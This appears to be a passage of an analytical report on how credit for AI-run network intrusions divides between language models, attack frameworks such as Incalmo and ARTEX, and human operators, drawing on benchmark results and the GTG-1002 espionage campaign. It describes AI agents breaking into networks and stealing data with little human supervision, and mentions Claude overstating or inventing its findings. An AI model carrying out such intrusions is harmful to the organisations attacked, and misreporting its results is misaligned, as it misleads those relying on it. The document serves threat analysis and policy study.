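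Another comparison tested small models (Haiku 3.5, GPT-4o mini and a Gemini Flash model) with Incalmo against large models without it. The small models took every asset on five of the ten hand-built networks and did better than the large models on nine. The large models didn't take every asset on any network. On one chain network, Sonnet 3.5 stole one file at the command line, while Haiku 3.5 stole all 25 with Incalmo. For these models, the human-built software mattered more than model size, which is a serious problem for anyone judging how dangerous a model is by testing it alone.

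*Autonomous Adversary* (2026) studied how agents move between computers in three conditions: working freely, following a structure they made themselves, and working through tasks defined by experts. The agents could complete whole attacks when they had closely specified tasks and set fields for recording their findings, though the system's own judges sometimes rejected real progress and accepted poor evidence. Still, the result suggests that Incalmo helps partly by providing a good breakdown of the job and a reliable memory, and that an expert could supply some of that in writing rather than code.

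Smaller models may need help from high-level layers for longer than larger ones. *Cochise* (2026) describes researchers replacing elaborate attack software with simpler versions as models improved, but notes that high-level layers still help small models with multi-host attacks. Small models are cheap, and many can run on a person's own computer, so an attacker may prefer a small model with a good layer to a leading model that a company can monitor.

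### Where the layer stopped helping

Incalmo's software couldn't make up for a model's wrong plan. In the ten-network version, every model failed on a network called Enterprise B. To reach the data there, an attacker had to scan the network from outside and then scan it again from a captured machine inside. Incalmo could do both scans, but the models never ordered the second one because other possible targets distracted them.

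The models also planned poorly on networks where they succeeded. On one network, Haiku 3.5 broke into all 15 outer web servers twice before it turned to the databases, which delayed it by 35 minutes. The choices that Incalmo leaves to the model therefore affect the outcome. The same code led to a complete theft, a partial one or none at all, depending on which model used it and what that model decided to do.

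The layer also failed on a network unlike those in the test. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had several attack systems and ten human professionals try to find and report weaknesses in a real university network of about 8,000 machines. Incalmo, with GPT-5 as its model, stalled during early reconnaissance and found nothing. Lin and colleagues blame its "rigid task graph". The network was also far larger than Incalmo's designers had planned for. They considered their method of searching for attack paths adequate for networks with hundreds of nodes.

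GPT-5 did better with less specialised software. In Codex, OpenAI's general programming agent, it reported seven weaknesses, of which 57% were valid, and outscored two of the ten professionals. It did better still in ARTEMIS, which Lin and colleagues built, outscoring five. ARTEMIS keeps a to-do list, writes instructions for assistant agents and checks their findings, but it leaves the attack commands to the models.

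This comparison is somewhat unfair to Incalmo. The researchers had designed one of its rivals on the university network, and the task was to list as many serious weaknesses as possible, whereas Incalmo is meant to get through a network to particular data. Incalmo also accepted only the list of addresses, not the longer instructions most of the other systems received. Even so, zero is a very poor result for software that had made such a difference on MHBench. The decisions people build into a layer help with targets like the ones they had in mind, but can get in the way with others.

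The same five tasks worked on 37 networks with different layouts, most of them generated by an algorithm, and the model had to find the route in each, so Incalmo was not designed around the solution to each network. The designers fitted only the library to the test, stocking it for the flaws in MHBench. Incalmo's record is therefore good evidence of how it handles unfamiliar layouts, but poor evidence of how it would handle unfamiliar flaws.

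### What the paper means by autonomous

Singer and colleagues call Incalmo autonomous because no person takes part once the run has started. They call PentestGPT semi-autonomous because a person carries out its commands and can advise it. In their survey of earlier work, they also apply "autonomous" to attack programs that have no language model, including Caldera. They therefore use the word to mean only that no person directs the run, whether a model makes the choices or programmers made them in advance.

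Anthropic uses the word in much the same sense. It says that the models had "minimal hand-holding" and that the prompts only introduced Incalmo, the scenario and the goal. This accurately describes what people did during the runs, but leaves out the thousands of lines of code they had written beforehand.

News coverage made it easier to mistake the system's autonomy for the model's. HSToday titled its article *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show How AI Can Autonomously Hack Enterprise Networks*, but explained in the text that the models weren't executing the commands themselves. Both statements are true if "AI" means the whole system.

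The paper's 2025 title is about using language models "to autonomously execute" attacks. Its later title calls Incalmo "an autonomous LLM-assisted system", so in that wording the system is autonomous and the language model is one of the things that help it.

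## Needing a tool and being directed by it

Runs succeeded on 37 networks with Incalmo and on three without it, so most of the successful runs depended on it, meaning they would have failed without it. Whether Incalmo directed those runs is a separate question about where the choices came from. Showing that a run depended on a tool therefore doesn't show that the tool, or its author, directed it.

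An intrusion can depend on something that doesn't direct it. Every AI-run intrusion needs electricity, for example, but nobody thinks the power company directs it. A tool can also direct an intrusion that doesn't need it. Orchestration code could force a strong model to follow a fixed playbook for the whole run, even if the model would do just as well without one.

### Dividing the credit between model and layer

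The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised the Shapley value, a way to divide a joint result among the players who produced it. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". If the players join one at a time, each gets credit for the change in the result when it joins. A player's share is the average of that credit over every possible order of joining.

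Measuring how much a model and an attack layer each contribute requires four results: with neither, with each alone, and with both. Researchers rarely have all four. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) notes that studies of AI agents seldom show directly how much of a gain comes from the model and how much from the software around it, and it varies the two independently to find out.

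Most of the figures come from the Incalmo experiments. Sonnet 4 succeeded on 3 of the 40 networks with a command line (a rate of 0.075) and on 37 with the layer (0.925). With neither the model nor the layer, the rate is obviously 0. Singer and colleagues didn't run the layer without a model, so the 0 used here for software alone is an assumption. Caldera, a rough stand-in that attacks without a language model, succeeded on none of the ten networks where they tried it.

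| Order of joining | Model adds | Layer adds |
|---|---|---|
| Model, then layer | 0.075 | 0.85 |
| Layer, then model | 0.925 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.5 | 0.425 |

The two shares add up to 0.925, the rate that the model and layer achieved together.

Suppose a hypothetical stronger model replaces Sonnet 4 and succeeds on 90% of the networks with a command line, while the joint rate stays at 0.925. The model adds 0.9 if it joins first and 0.925 if it joins second, so its share is 0.9125. The layer adds nothing if it joins first and 0.025 if it joins second, so its share is 0.0125.

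The layer's share has fallen by 97%, but its code still makes the same choices as before. The only change is that the model could now have made most of them itself. So the Shapley value can't measure direction, even if it measures dependence well.

Real models are already becoming more like the imaginary one. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, gave Claude Opus 4.6 an ordinary agent loop and standard attack tools, with no high-level action layer. They tested it on eight networks from MHBench, the collection built to test Incalmo, with a flag to capture on each target. The model captured at least one flag on six networks, every flag on four, and 67 of 164 flags in total. The operator sent one message to start each run and told the agent to continue when it occasionally paused. A smaller model, alias2-mini, captured no flags with the same software.

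Some of those networks were much smaller than the ones in the Incalmo study, and each run lasted only an hour, so six out of eight isn't directly comparable with three out of 40. But the difference still suggests that a layer's share can shrink quickly from one generation of models to the next.

Electricity shows even more clearly what the Shapley value leaves out. Adding it to the original calculation as a third player, without which nothing works, gives it a share of 0.32, the same as Sonnet 4's and more than the layer's 0.28. The arithmetic is correct, since the run does need electricity. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) raises a related problem with using the value to assign blame: whoever contributes more to a task may get more of the blame, which can conflict with ordinary ideas of responsibility.

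### What the calculation takes for granted

Even as a measure of dependence, the split between 0.5 and 0.425 is less informative than it looks. The model and the layer together achieved 0.85 more than the sum of their separate results. The Shapley value divides this joint gain equally, so each gets 0.425. The model's share is larger only because it succeeded on three networks with only a command line.

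The biologist Richard Lewontin objected to dividing joint effects between their causes. He thought it fair to compare two bricklayers by counting the bricks each lays, but absurd to compare amounts of mortar and brick when one man only prepares the mortar for the other. Northcott (2005) disagrees in *Comparing apples with oranges*, arguing that two causes can make comparable contributions even if the ways they work can't be measured on a common scale. The Shapley value avoids Lewontin's absurdity because it compares only how much of the wall gets built with and without each man. But it splits the part that needed both men equally by convention, so the equal split is not evidence of who did what.

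The zero for software alone is also doubtful. If software without a model succeeded on three networks, the layer's share would equal the model's, and if it succeeded on more, the layer's share would be larger. Some members of the Incalmo team had already built such software. *Perry* (Singer, Saquib and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for testing decoys and other ways of deceiving intruders. Its user writes each attacker as a state machine, a set of phases with rules for moving between them. One of these attackers repeats the steps of the Equifax intruders without a language model. Zero is therefore probably too low for networks that resemble Equifax's, though the same steps may not work on networks with a different structure.

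"Model alone" is also misleading, because the command-line runs used a prompt that a security expert helped Singer and colleagues write. An earlier command-line system, CyberSecEval3, got nothing on the ten hand-built networks with the same three models and a different prompt. Some of the 0.075 credited to Sonnet 4 is therefore probably due to the expert's help. If Sonnet 4 had scored 0 without that help, it and the layer would each have a share of 0.4625.

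Researchers could treat the expert's prompt as another player, or even value it line by line. *SkillShapley* (2026) calculates a value for each step of the written procedure an agent receives. Removing the highest-ranked steps clearly reduced performance. The same method could show which sentences of an attack playbook a model needs, though not which ones it follows.

Every additional player doubles the number of combinations to test. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tests all 32 combinations of five agent components with a small language model. The shares varied with the task. A component that makes the model reflect on its work had a share of 0.004 on questions that require several facts, but 0.065 on school maths problems. Planning had a negative share on both, so on average the agent did worse with a planning component than without it. A planning component presumably affects much of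 what an agent does, so it can strongly influence a run even if its contribution to success is negative.

The rates of 0.075 and 0.925 are based on the best of five trials on each network. Counting each trial separately would put the layer's share between 0.34 and 0.43.

### Who chose what in the Equifax run

Measuring how much a tool directs an agent requires a record of the choices in a run and who made them. *AgentSHAP* (2025) provides a partial measure by scoring a tool on how much the agent's answer changes when the tool is missing, regardless of the answer's quality. But a tool can also change the answer just by supplying a fact, without making any choices.

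A simpler method is to list the choices made during a run. Singer and colleagues published an account of Sonnet 4 using Incalmo on their copy of the Equifax network that is detailed enough for this.

| Choice | Who or what made it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The goal | Operator | Take data from a network at a given range of addresses |
| The first scan | Model | Scan the outer network, which revealed two vulnerable web servers |
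| Which server to attack | Model | One of the two |
| How to break in | Layer | A ready-made attack that matched the server's flaw |
| What to do at a dead end | Model | Leave the first server, break into the other and search it |
| How to use the passwords found there | Model | Enter all the databases |
| How to get the data out | Layer | Copy them to a web server and download them from there |
| When to stop | Model | When it signals that it has finished, unless time runs out first |

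The researchers here both wrote the layer and acted as the operators. If an operator used downloaded software instead, the framework's author could be a stranger, but the table would look the same.

The most revealing entry is the dead end, where the model broke into a server that gave no access to the rest of the network. The passwords were on the other server. The software that set up the network had placed them on one of the two at random, so the framework couldn't have specified in advance which server to attack. The model had to notice that the first break-in hadn't helped and try something else. A simpler program could have found the passwords without detecting the dead end by attacking both servers, which is roughly how Perry's Equifax attacker works. This makes the model's recovery less impressive as planning, but the model still chose what to do next.

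The layer's choices are also distinct from its developers' choices. Incalmo's developers wrote a rule for finding the shortest way out of a network. The software applied that rule to information it had gathered during the run and arrived at a route no person had picked. With a ready-made attack, the developers did decide beforehand how to exploit a particular flaw, but not on which machine.

Anthropic later compared runs on the same network with and without Incalmo. With only a command line, Sonnet 4.5 identified the program on the web server from a scan, recalled its flaw and wrote a working attack. It then used keys it found on the server to reach the databases, and took at least two files. For that run, both of Incalmo's entries in the table would move to the model. Without Incalmo, Sonnet 3.5 searched its own computer, concluded that the environment was too restricted and stopped before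 scanning the target network. With Incalmo, it stole the data from all 48 databases.

If Sonnet 4.5 used Incalmo, the layer would again determine how to break in and how to get the data out, even though the model has done both by itself. The table therefore depends on how the software divides the work, and a stronger model changes the table only if it uses the software differently. The Shapley value can change with a stronger model even if the software is used in the same way.

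Anthropic's wording has shifted between the two ideas. In its first account of Incalmo, it wrote that the models carried out the attacks autonomously. In the later comparison, it labels the network scan in the Incalmo run "Assisted" and reserves "Autonomous" for Sonnet 4.5 at the command line. No person steered either run, so the newer labels must refer to the technical choices.

### Counting and weighing choices

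The table attributes five choices to the model, two to the layer and one to the operator. The model therefore made 63% of the listed choices, but that figure depends on how finely the table divides the run. The first scan, for example, involved at least two choices. The model chose where to scan, and the layer chose the scanning programs and their settings. Splitting every entry this way would raise the layer's share considerably.

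The databases are a more extreme case. To empty 48 of them, the attacker had to enter each one and then take its data. In the log of Sonnet 3.5's run with Incalmo, the model did all of this with a single loop, a short piece of code that repeats the same orders for each database. The model made one choice if we count the pieces of code it wrote, and 96 if we count its orders to the layer. If we count the commands that ran on a computer, it made none, because the layer produced every command.

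Weighting each choice by the number of options open would not solve this, because it can give the most weight to choices that don't matter. Information theory measures the number of options in bits. A choice between two equally likely options counts as one bit, and each doubling of the options adds another. Choosing between the two web servers would count as one bit, and choosing among the nine attacks in an early version of Incalmo's library would count as about 3.2. Choosing the order in which to empty 48 databases would count as about 203 bits, even though the order made no difference to the attack.

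The weights also depend on how likely each option was. In *Measuring Causal Specificity*, Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015) use information theory to measure how finely a cause controls its effect. They show that the measure isn't well defined without a probability for each state of the cause. Incalmo's library has this problem. Before the scan, any of the nine attacks might be the right one, so the choice among them has some weight. Once the software knows the server's flaw, perhaps only one attack fits, and the choice has zero weight. Both figures are correct, but the first measures the choice before the scan and the second measures it afterward.

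The nearest existing measure comes from research on weapons and other automated systems. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) define the human share as the uncertainty about a system's final action that remains once the automation's part is known, divided by the initial uncertainty about that action. If a soldier must approve every shot but nearly always follows the machine's advice, anyone who knows the advice can predict the shot, so the soldier's share is close to 0. They conclude that the human share is often low even in systems that give people major functions.

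Douer and Meyer's calculation would be hard to apply to attack software. It would measure how much of a run remains unpredictable once the layer's part is known, but it assumes a system stable enough for its probabilities to be known or estimated over time. An intruder meets a different network each time, and often uses a new model within months. The calculation would also count pointless variation, such as the order in which the model goes through the databases, as part of the model's share.

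Weighting each choice by its effect on the result would remove the pointless ones, but it would measure dependence again. The layer's method of breaking in would count for a lot, while the order of the databases would count for nothing. But the method would count for less as soon as a model could find another way in, even though the layer would still choose it.

How closely a choice fits the target is a better guide to who directed the run, because it doesn't change with the strength of the model. Incalmo's ready-made attack and its rule for getting data out would work on many other networks. The model chose to leave one particular server for another and use the passwords found there, which made sense only on this network. By this standard, Incalmo directed very little of the run, even though without it Sonnet 4 had stolen data from only one of the 48 databases.

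## Tool servers, orchestration code and approvals in the GTG-1002 campaign

Singer and colleagues could list who chose what because they had the full log of a run on their own network. For real attacks, outsiders usually have only a summary from the company whose model the attackers used. The best-known is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), about a spying operation that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and disclosed that November. Anthropic attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002.

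The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, did most of the hands-on work and handled several targets at once. At one technology company, it searched the databases, extracted data and sorted the results by intelligence value.

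### What the tool servers left to Claude

GTG-1002 gave Claude its tools through MCP servers. One server ran commands on machines set up for security testing. Others controlled a web browser, analysed code, tested for weaknesses and checked whether an attack had worked. The underlying tools were mostly open-source scanners, password crackers and similar programs that professional testers use. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) adds that Claude Code ran on Kali Linux, which AISI also gave to the models it tested. The group's own code mainly connected these parts.

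Since Claude could run its own commands, the tool servers probably determined very little of what it did. In one intrusion that Anthropic describes, Claude found a flaw that let an outsider make a server send requests on the outsider's behalf. It then researched the flaw and wrote and tested an attack for it, whereas Incalmo would have taken a ready-made attack from its library. Claude also worked out for itself which stolen passwords opened which services, which was specific to the network where it found them.

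### What people did before and during the attacks

Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told the Wall Street Journal that the hackers attacked "literally with the click of a button", as quoted by VentureBeat. He gave more detail in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He said that an operator entered a target and clicked a button, but that people had first built the framework that the button started. Building that framework, he said, was "not autonomous" and was the hardest part of the system.

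People chose the targets and built the framework, but it isn't clear in which order. In a shorter post, Anthropic writes that the operators picked their targets and then developed the framework, whereas Klein describes a framework that already existed when an operator entered a target. The order could matter, because software written for a known victim may contain decisions that fit only that victim. But the operators used the same framework against about 30 organisations in several industries, so little of it can have been specific to any one of them.

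People also approved steps during the attacks. Anthropic lists three main approval points: moving from reconnaissance to exploitation, using stolen passwords to reach other machines, and deciding how much data to take and keep. Operators also authorised access to particularly sensitive systems. At each point Claude wrote up its findings, and Klein says it didn't continue until a person had reviewed them.

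Some of these approvals involved more choice than others. For exploitation, the operator approved or rejected a plan that Claude had already drawn up and tested. For data theft, the operator decided the final list of what to steal. CyberScoop also notes that Anthropic's diagram of the attack shows people sending the model back to do more work. Such an instruction directs the run more than a simple approval does.

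The attackers' working hours suggest that these pauses mattered. Klein said that they mostly worked from nine to six and took weekends off. His colleague Logan Graham said that they also took lunch breaks, at a House Committee on Homeland Security hearing published as *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). Anthropic offers this schedule as evidence that the group was Chinese. It would also fit a process in which Claude worked for a few hours, reached an approval point and waited for somebody to come back. A system that needed no human input could have run all night, although the operators may have had other reasons to stop it.

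### Who or what was autonomous?

Anthropic's full report contains two rather different accounts of how the attacks ran. In one, Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work "independently" while people supervised. In the other, Claude was an "execution engine within a larger automated system". It carried out technical actions, while orchestration code kept the attack state, managed transitions between phases and combined results from different sessions. The framework advanced the attack by sequencing Claude's responses and adapting later requests to what Claude had discovered.

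Both accounts can be true if "independently" means without a human operator. A model that gets its next task from a program is independent of the operators but not of the program. Singer and colleagues used "autonomous" in the same way for Incalmo. On this reading, Claude and the framework together did 80 to 90% of the work, and the figure doesn't show how much each did.

The rest of the text doesn't make the division of work clear either. Anthropic applies "autonomous" to the framework, to Claude and to single steps such as finding a vulnerability. In one paragraph, Claude breaks the attacks into tasks for other copies of itself. In the next, the orchestration code is separate from Claude and uses it. According to the shorter post and MITRE's record of the campaign, the human operators broke up the attacks. A letter to Anthropic from the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) instead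 describes Claude Code as "both the orchestrator and execution engine".

Anthropic is also unclear about memory. It credits Claude with keeping track of operations over several days, and the orchestration code with maintaining the attack state. Perhaps Claude wrote notes that the code stored and later returned to Claude.

If Claude divided up the work and decided when to move on, it was running most of the attack between approvals. If human-written code did this instead, people partly directed the attack even when they were away, because they had fixed the order of Claude's tasks. That direction was probably light, since scouting, breaking in, collecting passwords and then taking data is an order that suits almost any network, and each phase left Claude many choices that depended on the specific network. The approvals were fewer and shorter, but the people who gave them had just read about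 that particular victim.

### Testing the 80 to 90% figure

Anthropic estimates that human operators did 10 to 20% of the "total effort". It doesn't explain how it measured effort, but it gives times for two examples, which allow a rough check. The human share is the human time divided by the combined time of the humans and Claude.

| | Finding and exploiting a flaw | Taking data from a database |
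|---|---|---|
| Human time | 2–10 minutes | 5–20 minutes |
| Claude's time | 1–4 hours | 2–6 hours |
| Human share, least human time and most AI time | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| Human share, both at their shortest | 3.2% | 4.0% |
| Human share, both at their longest | 4.0% | 5.3% |
| Human share, most human time and least AI time | 14.3% | 14.3% |

The human share could therefore be anywhere from about 1 to 14%. The extremes are unlikely, since a longer AI run presumably gives the operator more to read. Pairing short operator times with short runs, and long with long, gives 3 to 5%. In the first example, the share reaches 10% only if the operator spends the full ten minutes on a run of an hour and a half or less. The examples thus suggest a smaller human share than Anthropic's own estimate.

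One explanation is that the operators did other work that the examples leave out, such as choosing targets and starting each operation. Another is that the 80 to 90% figure doesn't measure time. Anthropic has described it as a share of "tactical work" and, in the shorter post, of "the campaign". Graham described it as a share of the campaign's tasks in his written statement to the House Committee on Homeland Security, and as a share of the work that "previously required humans" in his spoken statement.

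These measures can produce very different results. Suppose a person would have needed 60 hours for what Claude did to a database in six. Twenty minutes of human review is 5.3% of the combined time the operator and Claude spent, but only about 0.6% of the labour the job would once have taken. Counting actions would also make the human share tiny, because Claude made thousands of requests at the peak of the campaign and the operators made a few decisions. Graham also offered a preliminary estimate that Claude did the work of ten people under one human manager. One person in eleven is 9%, close to the bottom of the 10 to 20% range, but that calculation counts Claude's work as ten hypothetical people.

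None of these versions clearly counts the work of building the framework. "Tactical work" would normally exclude it, and Graham said that the remaining 10 to 20% consisted of people reviewing Claude's outputs and directing the models. Klein didn't say how long the framework took to build, but if it took one person a 40-hour week, that would be four times as long as Claude's work in the two examples combined, at their longest. Adding that week would raise the human share of those two examples from about 5% to 80%, although the attackers could spread the building time over all their targets.

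That doesn't make 80% the right answer, because a week of programming and ten minutes of review are different kinds of contribution. We can't tell from the hours spent which of them shaped the attack on a particular company.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), which is about how to set danger levels for AI in hacking, still repeats the figure that AI "autonomously executed" 80 to 90% of tactical operations. Anthropic also wrote of "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign", which could mean per target. *BlueSTAR* (2026), a paper on automated defence, gives this as four to six decision points in total for a campaign against about thirty targets. If the figure was per target, the operators could have made as many as 180 decisions, though most attacks failed and may never have reached the later approvals.

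### The dispute over the evidence

Security researchers criticised the report within days. According to CyberScoop, British researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that the techniques were all "off-the-shelf" and that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces other organisations could use to recognise the attackers. The Stack reports that a specialist who writes as djnn made the same complaint and said little of the report was verifiable. Daniel Card called the report a "marketing stunt", and Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted that the attackers could get models to do what nobody else could. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* includes both remarks.

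The complaint about familiar tools is a fair comment on the campaign's novelty. Graham himself told Congress that the campaign produced no fundamentally new attack techniques. But the complaint has less to do with autonomy, as the comparison with Metasploit showed. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, considered the attacks trivial and thought the new and frightening part was orchestration "largely self-driven by the AI". Anthropic's account of that orchestration is unclear.

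Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, told Live Science that the campaign looked more like "advanced automation than true autonomy" and that existing frameworks and scripts could achieve similar efficiencies. If she is right, Claude's choices made little difference. Jen Easterly, a former head of the American cybersecurity agency CISA, asked which tasks AI had really accelerated and which ones standard tools could have done.

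Answering that question would require an ablation that runs the same framework against the same networks with fixed rules in place of Claude. Nobody has published one. Caldera's failure in the Incalmo experiments makes it unlikely that scripts could have done everything Claude did, especially writing an attack for a flaw it had just found, but they could well have done much of the scanning and password testing. Mitrokotsa also said that chaining complex phases without human checks remained difficult. That doubt was reasonable in November 2025, before Claude Mythos Preview took over AISI's simulated network.

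Anthropic bases its estimate on the operation's pace, the volume of requests and patterns of activity. At the peak, Claude received thousands of requests, often several per second. (The shorter post originally said thousands per second, which Anthropic corrected the next day.) Claude also took in far more data than it produced as text, which Anthropic considers a sign that it was analysing stolen information rather than writing explanations for a human reader.

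This speed is good evidence that nobody was typing the requests. But a simple script can also send several requests a second, so speed can't show whether Claude or the orchestration code decided what came next. Anthropic also acknowledges that it could see only the use of Claude. Its records wouldn't show any time an operator spent checking results in another program or writing the framework without Claude's help.

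Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared the missing indicators privately with technology companies, research laboratories and other partners. His statement answers the suspicion that none existed, but it doesn't help outsiders check the 80 to 90% figure.

Anthropic reports that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a discovery. Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. This is the most persuasive part of its account, because a company writing purely for marketing would be unlikely to include it.

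These errors also gave the human reviews a purpose. Software can test whether a password works, but it can't as easily judge whether a supposedly secret document is already public. According to Anthropic, the attackers had to validate all of Claude's results carefully. That is hard to reconcile with the first timed example, in which an operator may have spent as little as two minutes reviewing one to four hours of Claude's work. Either the operators did much of their checking elsewhere, or they weren't very careful.

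### How Anthropic's later reports use the word

Anthropic has since given more weight to the human-built software. Guru and colleagues, writing in June 2026, compared 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking and scored each for risk, based on the attacker, the model's contribution and the possible harm. GTG-1002 got the maximum score of 100, although it had used only 30 attack techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk attackers each used. Guru and colleagues attribute the higher score to scaffolding, the code and tools that the group built around Claude to chain its techniques together.

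They call Claude Code an "autonomous operator" even though people built what set this campaign apart. A reader could easily take the high score as a measure of what Claude can do alone.

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, is more careful, placing the hacking campaigns on a range instead of giving an overall percentage for AI's part in them. At one end, attackers consulted Claude while they wrote malicious software. Further along, Claude ran commands on victims' networks while a person made each decision about whom to target. At the far end, groups of agents attacked several victims in parallel for hours or days with minimal human input. Anthropic adds that people kept the decisions that mattered most to them, such as choosing targets and reviewing results, and that some of the most serious break-ins came from operations in which a person directed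 every step.

A range suits the evidence better than a single number because one group can operate at several levels of autonomy. A Russian espionage group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 chose its targets by hand, but its scheduled jobs renewed stolen access and copied victims' files with nobody involved. Anthropic puts those jobs at the autonomous end of the range. A timer is about the simplest kind of orchestration code, so "autonomous" here still means only that no person took part at the time.

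The same group shows how hard it can be to separate building a framework from running an attack. Its operators stepped in mainly to edit the written instructions, known as skills, that drove Claude's workflows. Such an edit might fix a general fault in the framework or tell Claude how to deal with one ministry's mail server. The operator could make either edit without sending Claude a message, but only the second would direct a particular intrusion.

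## Ready-made attack frameworks run by people who did not write them

The GTG-1002 group built its own framework, so the same people shaped the software and chose the victims. Since the summer of 2026, many attackers have instead used frameworks written by strangers. The operator still picks the victim, or at least the kind of victim, but may know little about breaking into networks. That knowledge comes from the framework's author, who may never have heard of the victim.

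Attackers were already interested in such software in September 2025, when the security company Check Point (2025) described HexStrike-AI, a new framework with an orchestration "brain" that can direct more than 150 specialised agents. Within hours of its release, people on the dark web were discussing how to use it against recently discovered flaws. A newer framework, ARTEX, has since spread much further.

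### How ARTEX spread

A developer who writes in Chinese under the name Autumn-27 released ARTEX on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), the developer said ARTEX was for authorised security testing within defined limits. Companies pay testers to break into their networks and report the weaknesses, and software that helps these testers can also help criminals.

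ARTEX has no language model of its own. The operator connects one from a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or DeepSeek and states a goal in ordinary language. Specialised agents then turn the goal into commands and run them. The FBI says that ARTEX needs little human involvement after the operator sets the first goal, and that people with minimal technical expertise can use it to attack several targets at once.

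Attackers have used ARTEX since at least August. In South Korea, they stole the personal information of about 67,000 people from financial institutions. Another attack went through a backup service run by the American software company ConnectWise and gave the attackers access to the systems of more than 2,250 customers. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributes it to a group called Storm-0940. In some intrusions, the attackers gained privileged access less than three hours after they first targeted the victim.

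Autumn-27 took the code down on 8 October. Cox (2026), in *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’*, quotes a statement from the developer, who denies any link to the attacks, calls malicious use "entirely counter to my original intent" and announces that ARTEX will become closed-source. But Cox spoke to several people who were still distributing copies. An English translation appeared on GitHub the day the original disappeared, and the FBI mentions altered versions and a commercial one.

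The most recent count is in The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026). Researchers found 8,427 consoles, the web pages from which operators control ARTEX, that were open to the internet at some point between 1 June and 24 November. About 90% first appeared after the developer withdrew the code. Around 4,200 were online in the final week.

These figures don't show how many attackers use ARTEX. The researchers counted internet addresses, so a console that moved to a new server counts twice. Many consoles also belong to researchers and professional testers. On the other hand, the count leaves out any console behind a firewall.

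### What operators typed after the first objective

Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) gives a rare view of the operators' side. The company found 2,557 systems that had hosted ARTEX, of which 1,608 were live. Ten had such poor security settings that anyone could access their full databases, which included the operators' instructions and the steps the agents took.

*How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the operators often set a goal and left the agents to pursue it. After that, they mostly asked about progress, such as whether the agents had broken into a target yet, and occasionally adjusted the priorities. Adjusting priorities is run-time direction, but asking about progress is closer to watching unless the operator acts on the answer.

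In one cryptocurrency campaign, the agents produced 400,791 messages on 292 objectives, or about 1,370 per objective, without further prompts from the operator. If the operator wrote each objective separately, human messages made up 0.07% of the total. This percentage is weak evidence of who chose the method, because the objectives may have included instructions on how to attack, and many of the agents' messages may have been routine.

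The campaign earned nothing. The agents sometimes mistook a successful reply from a cryptocurrency service's software for a successful theft. An operator who checked the accounts would presumably have noticed, so the lack of supervision may have made this attack less effective.

The agents in the ten databases did find serious weaknesses. In one case they independently discovered and carried out a supply chain attack, which reaches victims through a company the victims rely on. The FBI describes what is probably the same case, in which agents used exposed cloud credentials to tamper with a system for distributing iPhone apps. ARTEX's author could have told the agents to look for such weaknesses, but couldn't have known that this company had one.

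Ten databases are a small and probably unrepresentative sample. Operators who leave a database open to the internet are careless about security, and they may be just as careless about supervising their agents. Most of the campaigns were also opportunistic attempts to make money. A spy who wants documents from a particular ministry has more reason to steer the attack.

The databases also contain only what passed through ARTEX. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reports that at least a tenth of some 1,400 exposed copies ran alongside other malicious tools. If an operator used those tools by hand, the ARTEX database might show a run with no human direction even though a person did part of the work outside ARTEX.

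Experienced groups may use ARTEX differently. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that use it to "accelerate their existing workflows", including the Chinese espionage group Salt Typhoon. A group with an established workflow presumably gives ARTEX more instructions than a beginner does, or uses it for only part of the job. Check Point's finding is good evidence that an attack with ARTEX can run with almost no direction from its operator, but weak evidence that most attacks do.

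### Are the methods human and only the pace the machine's?

On 30 November, the American cybersecurity agency CISA issued an alert about ARTEX, Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and CyberStrikeAI. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) says that such frameworks let attackers work faster and on a larger scale, but don't change their techniques or the vulnerabilities they target. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) likewise describes attackers whose autonomous agents used standard tools.

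CISA is comparing attacks that use these frameworks with attacks that don't, and it tells defenders that familiar protections still matter. It doesn't assess how much a framework's author and the model each contribute, so its comparison doesn't show that people supply the methods and the model supplies only the speed.

CISA uses "techniques" to mean general categories, like those in ATT&CK. Human intruders also mostly use known techniques, but they still have to decide which one to try, on which machine and in what order.

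CISA also says the frameworks increase "the variety of attack paths pursued". An attack path leads through a particular network, so a framework author who has never seen that network can't have chosen the path. Speed may let attackers try more paths, but the model, the software or the operator still has to pick them during the run.

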